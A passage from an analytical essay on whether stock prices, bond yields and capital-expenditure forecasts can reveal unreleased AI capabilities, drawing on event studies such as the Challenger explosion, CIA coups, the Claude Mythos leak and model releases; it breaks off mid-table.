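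The shares still jumped when the news came out, so the price had not fully reflected the secret. Fohlin and Teodorescu think insiders held back because a sudden surge would have attracted Congress's attention. In Kyle's model, insiders would have held back anyway, to avoid driving up the price they had to pay.

Some people would like to encourage this kind of leak. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a forum post, raises the idea of subsidising prediction markets to draw out what people inside AI companies know. In Kyle's model this should help, because the subsidy replaces random traders as the insider's source of profit. The post also raises the concern that dangerous information could leak, and an AI company could reasonably see the subsidy as a reward for leaking its secrets.

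### The Challenger and its contractors

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. Four listed companies were its main contractors. Rockwell International built the shuttle and its main engines, Martin Marietta built the external fuel tank, Lockheed managed ground support, and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching that morning because they feared the boosters' seals, called O-rings, would not work properly in the cold. Most people learned of this problem on February 11, when the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated it. In June, a presidential commission blamed the seals for the explosion.

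*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) compared each company's return that day with its returns over the previous three months, and also followed the prices minute by minute.

| Company | Share of sales from NASA | 11:30 a.m. to 12:36 p.m. | Whole day | Distance from normal daily return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | 18.2% | −6.0% | −11.9% | 6.5 standard deviations |
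| Martin Marietta | 11.0% | −8.1% | −3.3% | 1.9 |
| Rockwell | 11.9% | −1.8% | −2.5% | 1.4 |
| Lockheed | 8.5% | −4.8% | −2.1% | 1.6 |

By the close, Thiokol stood out clearly. Maloney and Mulherin suggest that traders had identified the company responsible within minutes, because the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol at 11:52 when sell orders overwhelmed buy orders. Prices took longer to show this. When Thiokol first traded again, at 12:36, it was down less than Martin Marietta, which had done nothing wrong.

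Thiokol may have depended more on the shuttle. The writer James Surowiecki, who had told the story in a book, acknowledges in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) that this could explain part of the gap. Maloney and Mulherin reply that it can't explain most of it. The other three companies lost about a quarter of a percent for each percentage point of sales that came from NASA. At that rate Thiokol would have fallen by about 4.5%, which leaves more than seven points unexplained. This answer is good but rough, because it uses sales rather than profits, and the boosters may have been unusually profitable.

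The case therefore gives fairly strong support to the premises about exposure and ruling out other causes. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, another study of the accident, also found that any contagion was limited to contractors that earned more than 5% of their revenue from NASA.

The Challenger case is much weaker evidence that insiders trade. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported sale by a Thiokol insider that day, though junior engineers didn't have to report their trades. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol between the explosion and the halt avoided only about $114,000 in losses. Buying the other three stocks as they fell and selling at the close would have earned 0.5%, on a day when the Dow rose 1.1%. Traders may have worked out without inside information which part of a rocket was most likely to explode. Most of Thiokol's initial 6% drop came while the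 exchange had halted trading in the stock, so the price could have fallen with little or no selling by insiders.

Conditions were also unusually good for an outsider, because everyone knew the minute to start looking and there were only four main suspects. Even so, Maloney and Mulherin found only one newspaper, the *Chicago Sun-Times*, that reported how differently the four stocks had behaved. One brokerage analyst called Thiokol's fall an overreaction.

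### Share prices and secret coups

Better evidence that secrets can leak into prices comes from the Cold War. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) examines five governments that the CIA tried to overthrow, in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. Each government had taken property from foreign companies or threatened to, and those companies could expect to benefit from a coup. Dube and colleagues used declassified documents to date 22 secret events, mostly decisions to approve a coup or call one off. They then checked how the companies' shares performed over the next four days, adjusting for movements in the wider market.

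A company's exposure was the value of its seized assets divided by its earlier market value. For a company with an exposure of 100%, the average abnormal return was 9.4% over four days, with a standard error of 2.7%. It rose to more than 13% over 16 days, as expected if the information spread gradually.

Several checks make coincidence or public news an unlikely explanation:

- When Dube and colleagues dropped every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader, the effect grew to 12.5%.
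- Similar companies in the same industries, with no such stake in a coup, showed no effect.
- When they moved the dates forwards or backwards by 5 to 40 days, the effect disappeared.
- After decisions to call a coup off, the shares of a fully exposed company fell by 11.7%.

This strongly supports the premises that somebody trades on a secret and that the trading moves the price. Dube and colleagues couldn't identify the traders, but the secret could have reached them in many ways. For example, Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemala operation, had sat on the board of United Fruit, the company that stood to gain from it.

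Cuba was the exception, with virtually no effect. Newspapers may have already reported so much about American plans that traders learned nothing new from a secret approval. Or traders may have expected the operation to fail. A flat price can therefore mean that there is no secret, that the information is already widely known, or that the people who know it doubt it will have much effect.

The study's findings on exposure are less encouraging. The average company's exposure was only 17.9%, so its shares gained about 1.6% over the four days. If a share normally moves 1.5% a day, the noise over four days is about 3%, and nobody watching a single company would have noticed the gain. Dube and colleagues could detect it by averaging over 22 dates, which they had because the government had declassified them.

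### Common signals and rare ones

Bayes' rule describes how much a signal should change someone's mind. In its simplest form:

**Odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio**

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the hidden capability exists than if it does not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company has an unreleased model far better than its public one. The analyst looks for two signals. The first is a higher spending forecast, which is common in a boom whether or not the company has such a model. The second is an urgent order for far more computing power than the company's existing products could use. The probabilities in this table are invented.

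| Signal | Probability if the model exists | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the model if the signal appears | Chance if it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher spending forecast | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 24% | 8% |
| Urgent computing order | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% | 15% |

A company with a hidden model nearly always raises its forecast, but the increase barely changes the analyst's estimate, because companies without such a model usually raise theirs too. The urgent order is rare even when the model exists, but it is much more informative when it appears. The forecast is more useful when it doesn't rise, because a company that fails to raise its forecast in a boom probably doesn't have an extraordinary hidden model.

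In the coup study, eight of the 22 secret events, or 36%, were followed by a four-day return in the top tenth of the normal range. An ordinary period has a 10% chance of such a return by definition, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 3.6. If a company's shares go through 125 four-day periods, about two years of trading, and a secret decision precedes four of them, an investor who suspected a coup after every top-tenth return would be right only about 11% of the time. Although the leak was real, most attempts to spot it as it happened would have been false alarms.

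The analyst also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a chipmaker's shares rise because an AI company has raised its spending forecast, the rise adds little evidence about a hidden model beyond the forecast itself.

### The premises applied to a hidden AI model

An OpenAI employee who knows about an extraordinary unreleased model can't buy OpenAI shares on a stock exchange. The obvious alternative is to buy shares in a linked company, such as a supplier or an investor, which lawyers call shadow trading. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer would probably buy his employer. Seven minutes later he bought options on a different drug company, Incyte, and he made about $107,000 when its shares rose on the news. A jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024, and his appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Wilson,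 MacKay and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?*

About one in five public companies now explicitly ban shadow trading, and some technology companies are extending their trading rules to prediction markets. Such rules don't stop everybody, as OpenAI's dismissal of an employee suggests, but they probably reduce informed trading.

It is also hard to know which linked company to watch. Wilson and colleagues used a language model to rate how similar takeover targets were to other listed companies, based on their annual reports, then checked whether the most similar companies' shares gained most when the takeover was announced. Across 30 takeovers and 217 pairs of companies, the correlation between similarity and share gains was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An outsider looking for signs of an OpenAI secret in other companies' shares may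 have no better way to choose which companies to watch.

Google DeepMind's staff can trade shares in their parent company, Alphabet, but like American Smelting in Alchian's comparison, Alphabet is too large and varied for one secret to stand out in its share price.

Anthropic has much greater exposure because it has little other business, but it is also enormous. If a hidden model added $50 billion to its value, the gain would equal about 2.5% of the $2 trillion peak it reached on its first day of trading, and a seventh of the value it lost that afternoon. Its price history is also still too short to estimate its normal return.

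Even the direction of the effect on the share price is uncertain. A secret order for lithium could only help a lithium producer, but a model with remarkable hacking abilities might either earn a lot of money or attract regulators and face a long delay before launch. An insider who knew exactly what the model could do might still not know whether to buy or sell.

Ruling out other causes is probably the hardest part. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989) found that news about the economy could explain no more than about a third of the variation in the American stock market's returns, and that many large moves came on days without any major news. A rise in Alphabet's shares could reflect advertising sales, a court ruling, interest rates or a rival's setback, or it could have no identifiable cause. Alchian had a short list of metals, each with its own producer, but nobody has a comparable list for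 AI, because a company buys much the same chips and electricity whether its model turns out to be disappointing or extraordinary.

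## What share prices and bond yields have registered about AI

Outsiders had a short list of companies to watch for one hidden model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which a leak exposed in March 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That mattered to companies that sell protection against hackers, such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. All three are publicly traded and do little besides security, which makes them about as close to a Lithium Corporation as the AI industry has produced. It is also fairly clear when different groups learned about the model.

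### Claude Mythos and the security companies

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on February 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Early signs in training had worried the company enough that it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. Anthropic had never done such a check before, so some employees must have suspected even earlier that Mythos was special.

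The public learned about Anthropic's Mythos model on the night of March 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. In one of them, a draft announcement, Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and warned that it was far ahead of other models at hacking. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and said that a small group of customers was already testing it. The story appeared at 10:27 p.m. in New York, hours after the stock market closed, so most investors could first act on it on March 27.

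Cybersecurity shares fell that day. NCT, a news site citing CNBC, reported losses of 4.5% for an iShares cybersecurity fund, roughly 6% for CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Zscaler, and 9% for Tenable. Most of the fall came early, with CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Zscaler all down by more than 5% within two hours of the opening (Sharecast News, 2026).

The rest of the market fell too. The Nasdaq index lost 2.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026), and Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026) attributed the decline to the war with Iran. If security shares normally move one for one with the Nasdaq, the abnormal loss was about 2.4% for the fund and about 4% for the three companies, so nearly half of the fund's fall was probably unrelated to Mythos. The abnormal loss was even smaller if these shares normally swing more than the Nasdaq,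 as they may well do.

Analysts at the bank Berenberg thought investors had overreacted. In a note quoted by Sharecast News, they estimated that tools for writing safer code address only about 1.2% of the security market. They expected more trouble for Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, which help customers find and manage flaws. Tenable fell furthest of the shares on CNBC's list, much as Morton Thiokol did after the Challenger explosion. But Okta, which manages logins, and Netskope, which protects cloud services, each lost more than 7%, so investors don't seem to have distinguished very carefully between companies.

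Investors also kept changing their minds. The iShares fund regained its loss within a week, according to TradingPedia (2026). On April 7 Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available (Fortune, 2026). Two days later the shares of many software and security companies dropped sharply. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* attributes this fall to the announcement, although the leak had already revealed the main point. CrowdStrike lost 7% that day, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026). By May 21 security shares had had their best rally on record, which Benzinga also attributes to Mythos.

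Both reactions are easy to explain in hindsight, because a model that finds flaws could replace some security products or frighten companies into buying more of them. If an employee who fully understood Mythos in February had bet against CrowdStrike, the bet would have looked good on April 9 but quite possibly mistaken six weeks later.

### The month before the leak

If the secret had affected prices, security shares should have done unusually badly between February 24 and March 26. They had been doing badly in February, but for a publicly known reason.

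At 1 p.m. on February 20, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, an experimental tool that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. Security shares began falling within minutes, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% the following Monday, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). CrowdStrike fell nearly 17% over four days, its worst such stretch since 2022.

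The selling began four days before Mythos's internal use, right after a public announcement, so the overlap between the end of that slide and the first days of internal use is weak evidence of a leak. A fund tracking the sector had already fallen for seven weeks in a row, so the decline began well before Anthropic's staff had the model. In mid-March, *Disrupted or Discounted?* (Gannatti and Kuramshina, 2026) still attributed the sector's low valuations to Anthropic's public releases and to "vibe coding", in which people build software by describing what they want to an AI.

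CrowdStrike's shares fell more on news of a code scanner than on news of a much more powerful model, so the size of a price move is a poor guide to how capable the AI behind it is.

A formal event study of the weeks before the leak would face two difficulties. First, using January and February to estimate normal returns would treat a slump as normal, so further losses in March would look unremarkable. Second, ordinary price movements could hide a small early loss. Assume, for illustration, that CrowdStrike's shares typically move 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. Over the 23 trading days from February 24 to March 26, that noise adds up to 3% × √23, or about 14%. The abnormal loss on March 27 was about 4%. If half of that loss had occurred before the leak, the 2% drop would have been too small to distinguish from the noise.

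Even a drop in share prices just before Nolan's story would have been easy to misread. The Nasdaq fell 2.4% on March 26, hours before the story appeared, and AP's *Wall Street falls to its worst drop since the Iran war* (2026) attributed the fall to fading hopes of peace.

The fall on March 27 is evidence against a complete leak. If prices had already reflected everything that Anthropic's staff and early customers knew, a news story making that knowledge public would not have moved them. A partial leak is still possible, because in Kyle's model an insider who trades once moves the price only halfway to the true value.

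For some time before March 26, the draft announcement was publicly accessible. Two security researchers found it independently, and anybody else could have found it and bet against Tenable that afternoon. Such information is public in Eugene Fama's terms, but it can't affect a price until somebody reads it and trades.

### A week's delay for DeepSeek and none for Kimi

Investors can also be slow to react to public information. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model roughly as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Yet share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after data on R1's adoption and analyses by outsiders had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial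 Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares this with the release of Kimi K3 by another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, on July 16, 2026. Kimi K3 was also close to the best models at the time, but this time prices reacted almost immediately. The figures below show changes between the closing prices on the first and last days of each period.

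| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia's entire 17% loss between Friday, January 24, 2025, and Monday, January 27, came in one trading day, a week after the release.

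Anyone could download R1 that week, test it and look up its price, yet investors still needed download figures and other people's analyses to work out what it might mean for chip sales. They have none of this information about a model that only its developer's staff can use. The staff know more about the model, but they can't easily infer its effect on Nvidia's revenue from a good score on a mathematics test. Since investors took a week to assess a freely available model, prices seem unlikely to reflect a hidden one promptly.

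Investors' first conclusion about R1 was also doubtful. Most of the evidence for its low cost came from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned it. Demand for AI chips did not fall in the following eighteen months.

The two episodes also show that a model's effect on share prices depends heavily on how investors expect it to affect particular businesses. R1 suggested that developers might need far fewer chips, so chipmakers' shares fell most. Kimi K3 cost nearly as much to use as the leading American models and mainly added another competitor. It was most likely to hurt Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell similar models and have little other business. Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models but have large businesses elsewhere, and their shares hardly moved.

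Anyone trying to detect Kimi K3 before its release should therefore have watched Zhipu's shares rather than Nvidia's. Similarly, a hidden breakthrough at OpenAI might cause an unexplained fall in Anthropic's shares, though probably a much smaller one in percentage terms because Anthropic is far bigger than Zhipu.

Taboga warns that these are raw price changes and that other news affected both periods. In July 2026, companies reported earnings, semiconductor shares fell more widely and the war with Iran escalated again, so it is hard to say how much of Nvidia's 4.6% loss came from Kimi. Zhipu's 35% loss is so much larger than anything else in the table that the general market can hardly explain it.

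### AI-exposed shares around 29 releases

Averaging over many releases removes some of this noise. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. They measured weekly growth in AI use by tokens, spending and number of users. For each listed company they then estimated an "AI beta", or how strongly its shares rise in weeks when AI use grows quickly, after allowing for the wider market.

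They compared companies in the top and bottom fifths by AI beta around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the day of a release to five trading days later, the high-beta companies outperformed the low-beta ones by 1.7% on average. Adjusting for standard influences on returns, such as company size and recent performance, cut the gap to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. Releases by less prominent developers had a weaker effect.

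High-beta companies beat low-beta ones by 0.34% a week even in weeks with no frontier release, so about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.7% gap would probably have appeared over a period of that length anyway. The rest is reasonable evidence that investors revise their views when a strong model comes out.

It would be hard to turn this into a detection tool, because the companies with high AI betas are quite different from the ones an analyst would pick as AI-exposed by common sense. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, has the highest AI beta in the S&P 500. The chipmaker AMD is near the bottom, and the average for high-technology companies is close to zero.

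### Why a boom or a catastrophe should raise interest rates

Share prices depend on how much AI will change the economy and on which companies will profit. Government bond prices depend much less on who profits. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first posted in January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this difference to argue that interest rates show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) summarises this reasoning and builds on it.

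An extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich, so people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save. People who expect to be dead by then also have little reason to save. Both groups would rather spend now, or borrow to spend. The real interest rate (the rate after inflation) then has to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

Economists write this condition as the Euler equation. For a one-year loan it is:

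**1 + r = (1 + ρ) ÷ [(1 − p) × E(1 + g)^−γ]**

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the chance of a catastrophe that makes money useless, and g is the growth of people's spending. E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

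Suppose that impatience is 1%, γ is 1, and everyone is sure that spending will grow by 2% and that there is no risk of catastrophe. The interest rate is then 1.01 × 1.02 − 1, or 3.0%. Different expectations change the rate as follows.

| Expectation for the next year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% for certain | 3.0% |
| A 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% | 5.3% |
| Growth of 2%, with a 2% chance of catastrophe | 5.1% |
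| Equal chances of growing by 22% and shrinking by 18% | −0.9% |

The last row has the same average growth as the first, but the interest rate is almost four points lower because people who fear hard times save as a precaution. AI could have the same effect if many people think it might either make them rich or put them out of work.

Long-term bond yields should rise even when investors expect a boom to be years away. If everyone expected ten years of 2% growth followed by twenty years at 10%, the same equation would put the yield on a thirty-year bond at about 8.3% after inflation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that long-term Treasury yields averaged around 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, before subtracting inflation. Yields that low are hard to reconcile with a general belief that explosive growth was coming.

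One objection is that investors who believe in a boom or a catastrophe can't profit from it. They could bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when yields rise. If the real yield on a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 3% to 4%, its price would fall by about 25%. But they would profit from that fall only if other investors came to share their view in time. Their winnings are useless if the catastrophe arrives first, and in a boom they collect the money when everybody is already rich and an extra dollar matters little.

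Believers can still benefit by saving less or borrowing more, and spending the money while it is still worth something. If enough people did so, interest rates would rise even if nobody won a bet. But this takes a great many people. A few thousand well-informed savers spending more will not move the market for US government debt, whereas a single hedge fund can correct the price of a mispriced share.

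This objection seems close to decisive for hidden capability. Few employees of an AI company would know about an extraordinary model, and the Treasury market is one of the most heavily traded in the world. By the time enough people had changed their saving plans to move interest rates, the model would hardly be a secret. Investors might still guess at it from public clues, but yields would then reflect public information.

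### What Treasury yields did around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether bond yields respond to AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

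To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured how yields had moved around those. Ten-year bond yields fell more in the 15 trading days on either side of a release than they did around nearly all the random dates. After adjusting for the many different bonds tested, the probability of such a strong result by chance is 3.9%. With 30 days on either side, it rises to 13%, which most economists would not count as significant. A different test, which shifts the yield series forwards and backwards in time, gives 8% and 15% for the two windows. The fall is probably real, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

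Yields fell more around releases that seemed to bring good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group and showed no significant change around the second.

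This is the opposite of what a reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish would have guessed, since faster progress should bring a boom or a catastrophe nearer and push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi calculate what investors must have believed if the simple theory is right and γ is 2. On average, each release would have lowered the growth they expected by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it would have lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either a catastrophe or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. (The second number is twice the first because γ doubles the effect of growth on the interest rate.)

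Over 30 releases, the annual probability of an extreme outcome falls by a total of 2.93 percentage points. Since a probability can't go below zero, unless other news kept raising it between releases, investors would have had to start in 2022 with a probability of at least 2.93% and lower it with each release, which is hard to believe.

Other economists have therefore suggested explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without making investors gloomier about growth:

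- Caleb Maresca argues that the gains may go to people who own shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds might then expect to be poorer, even though the economy as a whole grows faster.
- Ricardo Caballero points out that rich households save a larger part of what they gain. An AI boom that makes them richer therefore increases the demand for safe places to keep money.
- Howard Kung and colleagues think that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield.

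Andrews and Farboodi found some evidence against the explanation based on government finances. If investors had come to see American debt as safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have changed around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. They can't tell which of the other explanations is right. They also found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. This is compatible with what Borri and colleagues found, because gains for some companies and losses for others can cancel out in an index.

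A fall in yields has many possible explanations, so it is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI. Yields could fall because investors expect slower growth, or because they expect faster growth and think the rich will save the proceeds.

Working from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, Björkegren added many more open-weight models, including those from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and found another complication. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the releases of 24 closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and rose by about the same amount around the releases of 23 open ones. For all 47 together, the change was roughly zero.

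Björkegren suggests that investors may expect open and closed models to spread the gains from AI differently, or that companies borrow more to invest when they can run models themselves. Release dates may also coincide with other events that move the bond market. Andrews and Farboodi report that adding Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample makes little difference, so the result seems to depend on the choice of open models.

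The finding most relevant to hidden capability is that, in Björkegren's data, the movement in yields had no meaningful relationship with how well a model performed or how close it was to the frontier. If bond investors were measuring capability, stronger models should have moved yields more. Whether anyone could download the model made a much bigger difference, but outsiders can find that out without bond data.

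### Movements before the release date

All of these results concern models that their developers had released or that a reporter had exposed. They give fairly good evidence that investors respond to published capability. The only hint that prices also reflect unpublished capability is that some prices start moving before the release or report.

In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Borri and colleagues also find that shares with high AI betas start to outperform other shares before frontier releases, with little sign of this before lesser ones. Andrews and Farboodi mention outsiders' early access to models as a possible reason for the early fall in yields. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and American and British government institutes tested o1 before its release.

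But investors may have anticipated the launch without knowing anything about the model's quality. Companies advertise launches, and journalists write about them beforehand. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on August 3, 2025, four days before OpenAI launched the model. Bettors in that market needed to know only the launch schedule.

Releases also came so close together that the days before one were often the days after another. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. A fall in yields on November 13 would count as both a movement after GPT-5.1 and a movement before Gemini 3 Pro. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects of overlapping releases, but it can fully separate them only if every release affects yields in the same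 way, which they acknowledge may not be true.

Yields fell before the 17 releases that brought good news about AI progress, but not clearly before the 13 that brought bad news. This could mean that some investors already knew which models would impress people, but it could also result from how Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases. They used the change in the Metaculus forecast from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, so any public news in the days before a release, such as a rival's impressive model, could have moved both the forecast and the yields. A better test would sort the releases using only forecast changes after each launch, then check whether prices had already moved in the right direction.

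Even if the early movement came from leaks, it starts only two or three weeks before a release. GPT-4 stayed hidden for about seven months, so such a signal would have appeared only near the end of that period.

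## What capital-expenditure guidance says about capability

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the biggest buyers of AI hardware, give investors guidance on the year's capital expenditure and revise it when they report quarterly results. These forecasts come from managers who may have seen unreleased models, whereas share prices mostly reflect what outsiders believe.

A higher capital-expenditure forecast could be evidence of capability because the money buys computers that will train future models, or because managers who have seen a remarkable model may want to spend more. Only the second reason applies to a model that already exists in secret, since the company trained that model on computers it paid for earlier.

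### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

At the end of October 2026, the four companies together expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026). They had spent about $410 billion in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* also shows how the forecasts changed during the year.

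| Company | January forecast for 2026 | July forecast | October forecast | Spent in third quarter (change on a year earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion (+118%) |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion (+114%) |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | About $45 billion (about +30%) |
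| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion (+80%) |

(The Microsoft figures in the last column are what remains after subtracting the other three from the total.)

The companies have mostly not given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year unless the industry deliberately slows down.

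These totals depend on what they include. A July estimate by the data firm FactSet put the big cloud companies' 2026 spending near $800 billion, but it included finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Some computing capacity may hardly appear in capital expenditure. Meta, for example, is funding only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent to use them.

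A forecast can also change for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity to it late. An outsider who saw only the lower number might have concluded that Microsoft was losing confidence.

### From dollars to a trained model

An outsider has to estimate six things to infer capability from a spending figure, and companies disclose very little about most of them.

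Only part of these companies' capital expenditure goes on AI servers. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. The 65% includes machines for ordinary services such as search and email, so the share for AI servers must be lower. Amazon's capital expenditure also includes warehouses. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's $78.7 billion of capital expenditure that quarter, and AWS also does plenty of computing unrelated to AI.

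A new generation of chips usually does more computing per dollar, so the same budget buys more computing each year. But if memory or power equipment becomes more expensive, a company has to raise its spending forecast just to buy the computers it had already planned. Alphabet designs its own AI chips, so a dollar of its spending probably buys a different amount of computing than a dollar of Meta's.

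Much of the spending in a 2026 forecast will affect models that appear in 2027 or later. A company may pay for land and a building long before it installs any chips. Meta won't start leasing the Texas site until 2028 or the Louisiana site until 2029. After installing the chips, the developer still has to train a model. According to the LessWrong user gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026), outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

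**The split between training and inference.** A company can use its chips to create models or to run them for customers (inference). The best public estimate of the split is for OpenAI. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development, including training, and $2 billion to inference.

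That estimate covers 2024, when OpenAI had far fewer customers than it has now. Evidence from 2026 is less complete, but suggests that inference takes up a lot of the four companies' computing. Amazon told investors that most of its spending is for AWS, which rents computers to other businesses. Meta said that its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta succeeds, it could free many chips for training without spending more.

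Even the computing that a company reserves for research mostly doesn't go into its best model. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released used only a minority of its research computing in 2024. The rest went to work such as experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. A company with a fixed budget could therefore multiply the size of its largest run by cancelling experiments.

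Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year.

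These results may not carry over to frontier models, because Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run 4 times as efficient.

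Estimates based on real models vary widely. A critic in the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objects that one method produced results from 1.15 to more than 19,000, and far higher ones when it included Grok 4.

More computing can also disappoint. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) observed that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which had the largest known pretraining runs, didn't seem much better than models trained with far less computing. (It added that GPT-4.5 was better in many respects and had probably received poor reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback.)

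### How wide the answer is

Suppose an outsider wants to estimate the largest training run that Alphabet could do with the chips it buys in 2026. The calculation multiplies the budget by each link in turn:

**Operations in the run** = spending × share on AI servers × operations per second per dollar × share of top speed achieved × share for research and training × share of that for one run × seconds

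The budget is $200 billion, the middle of Alphabet's forecast, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. This simplified calculation treats all the chips as arriving in time and leaves out those bought in earlier years. The remaining values are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
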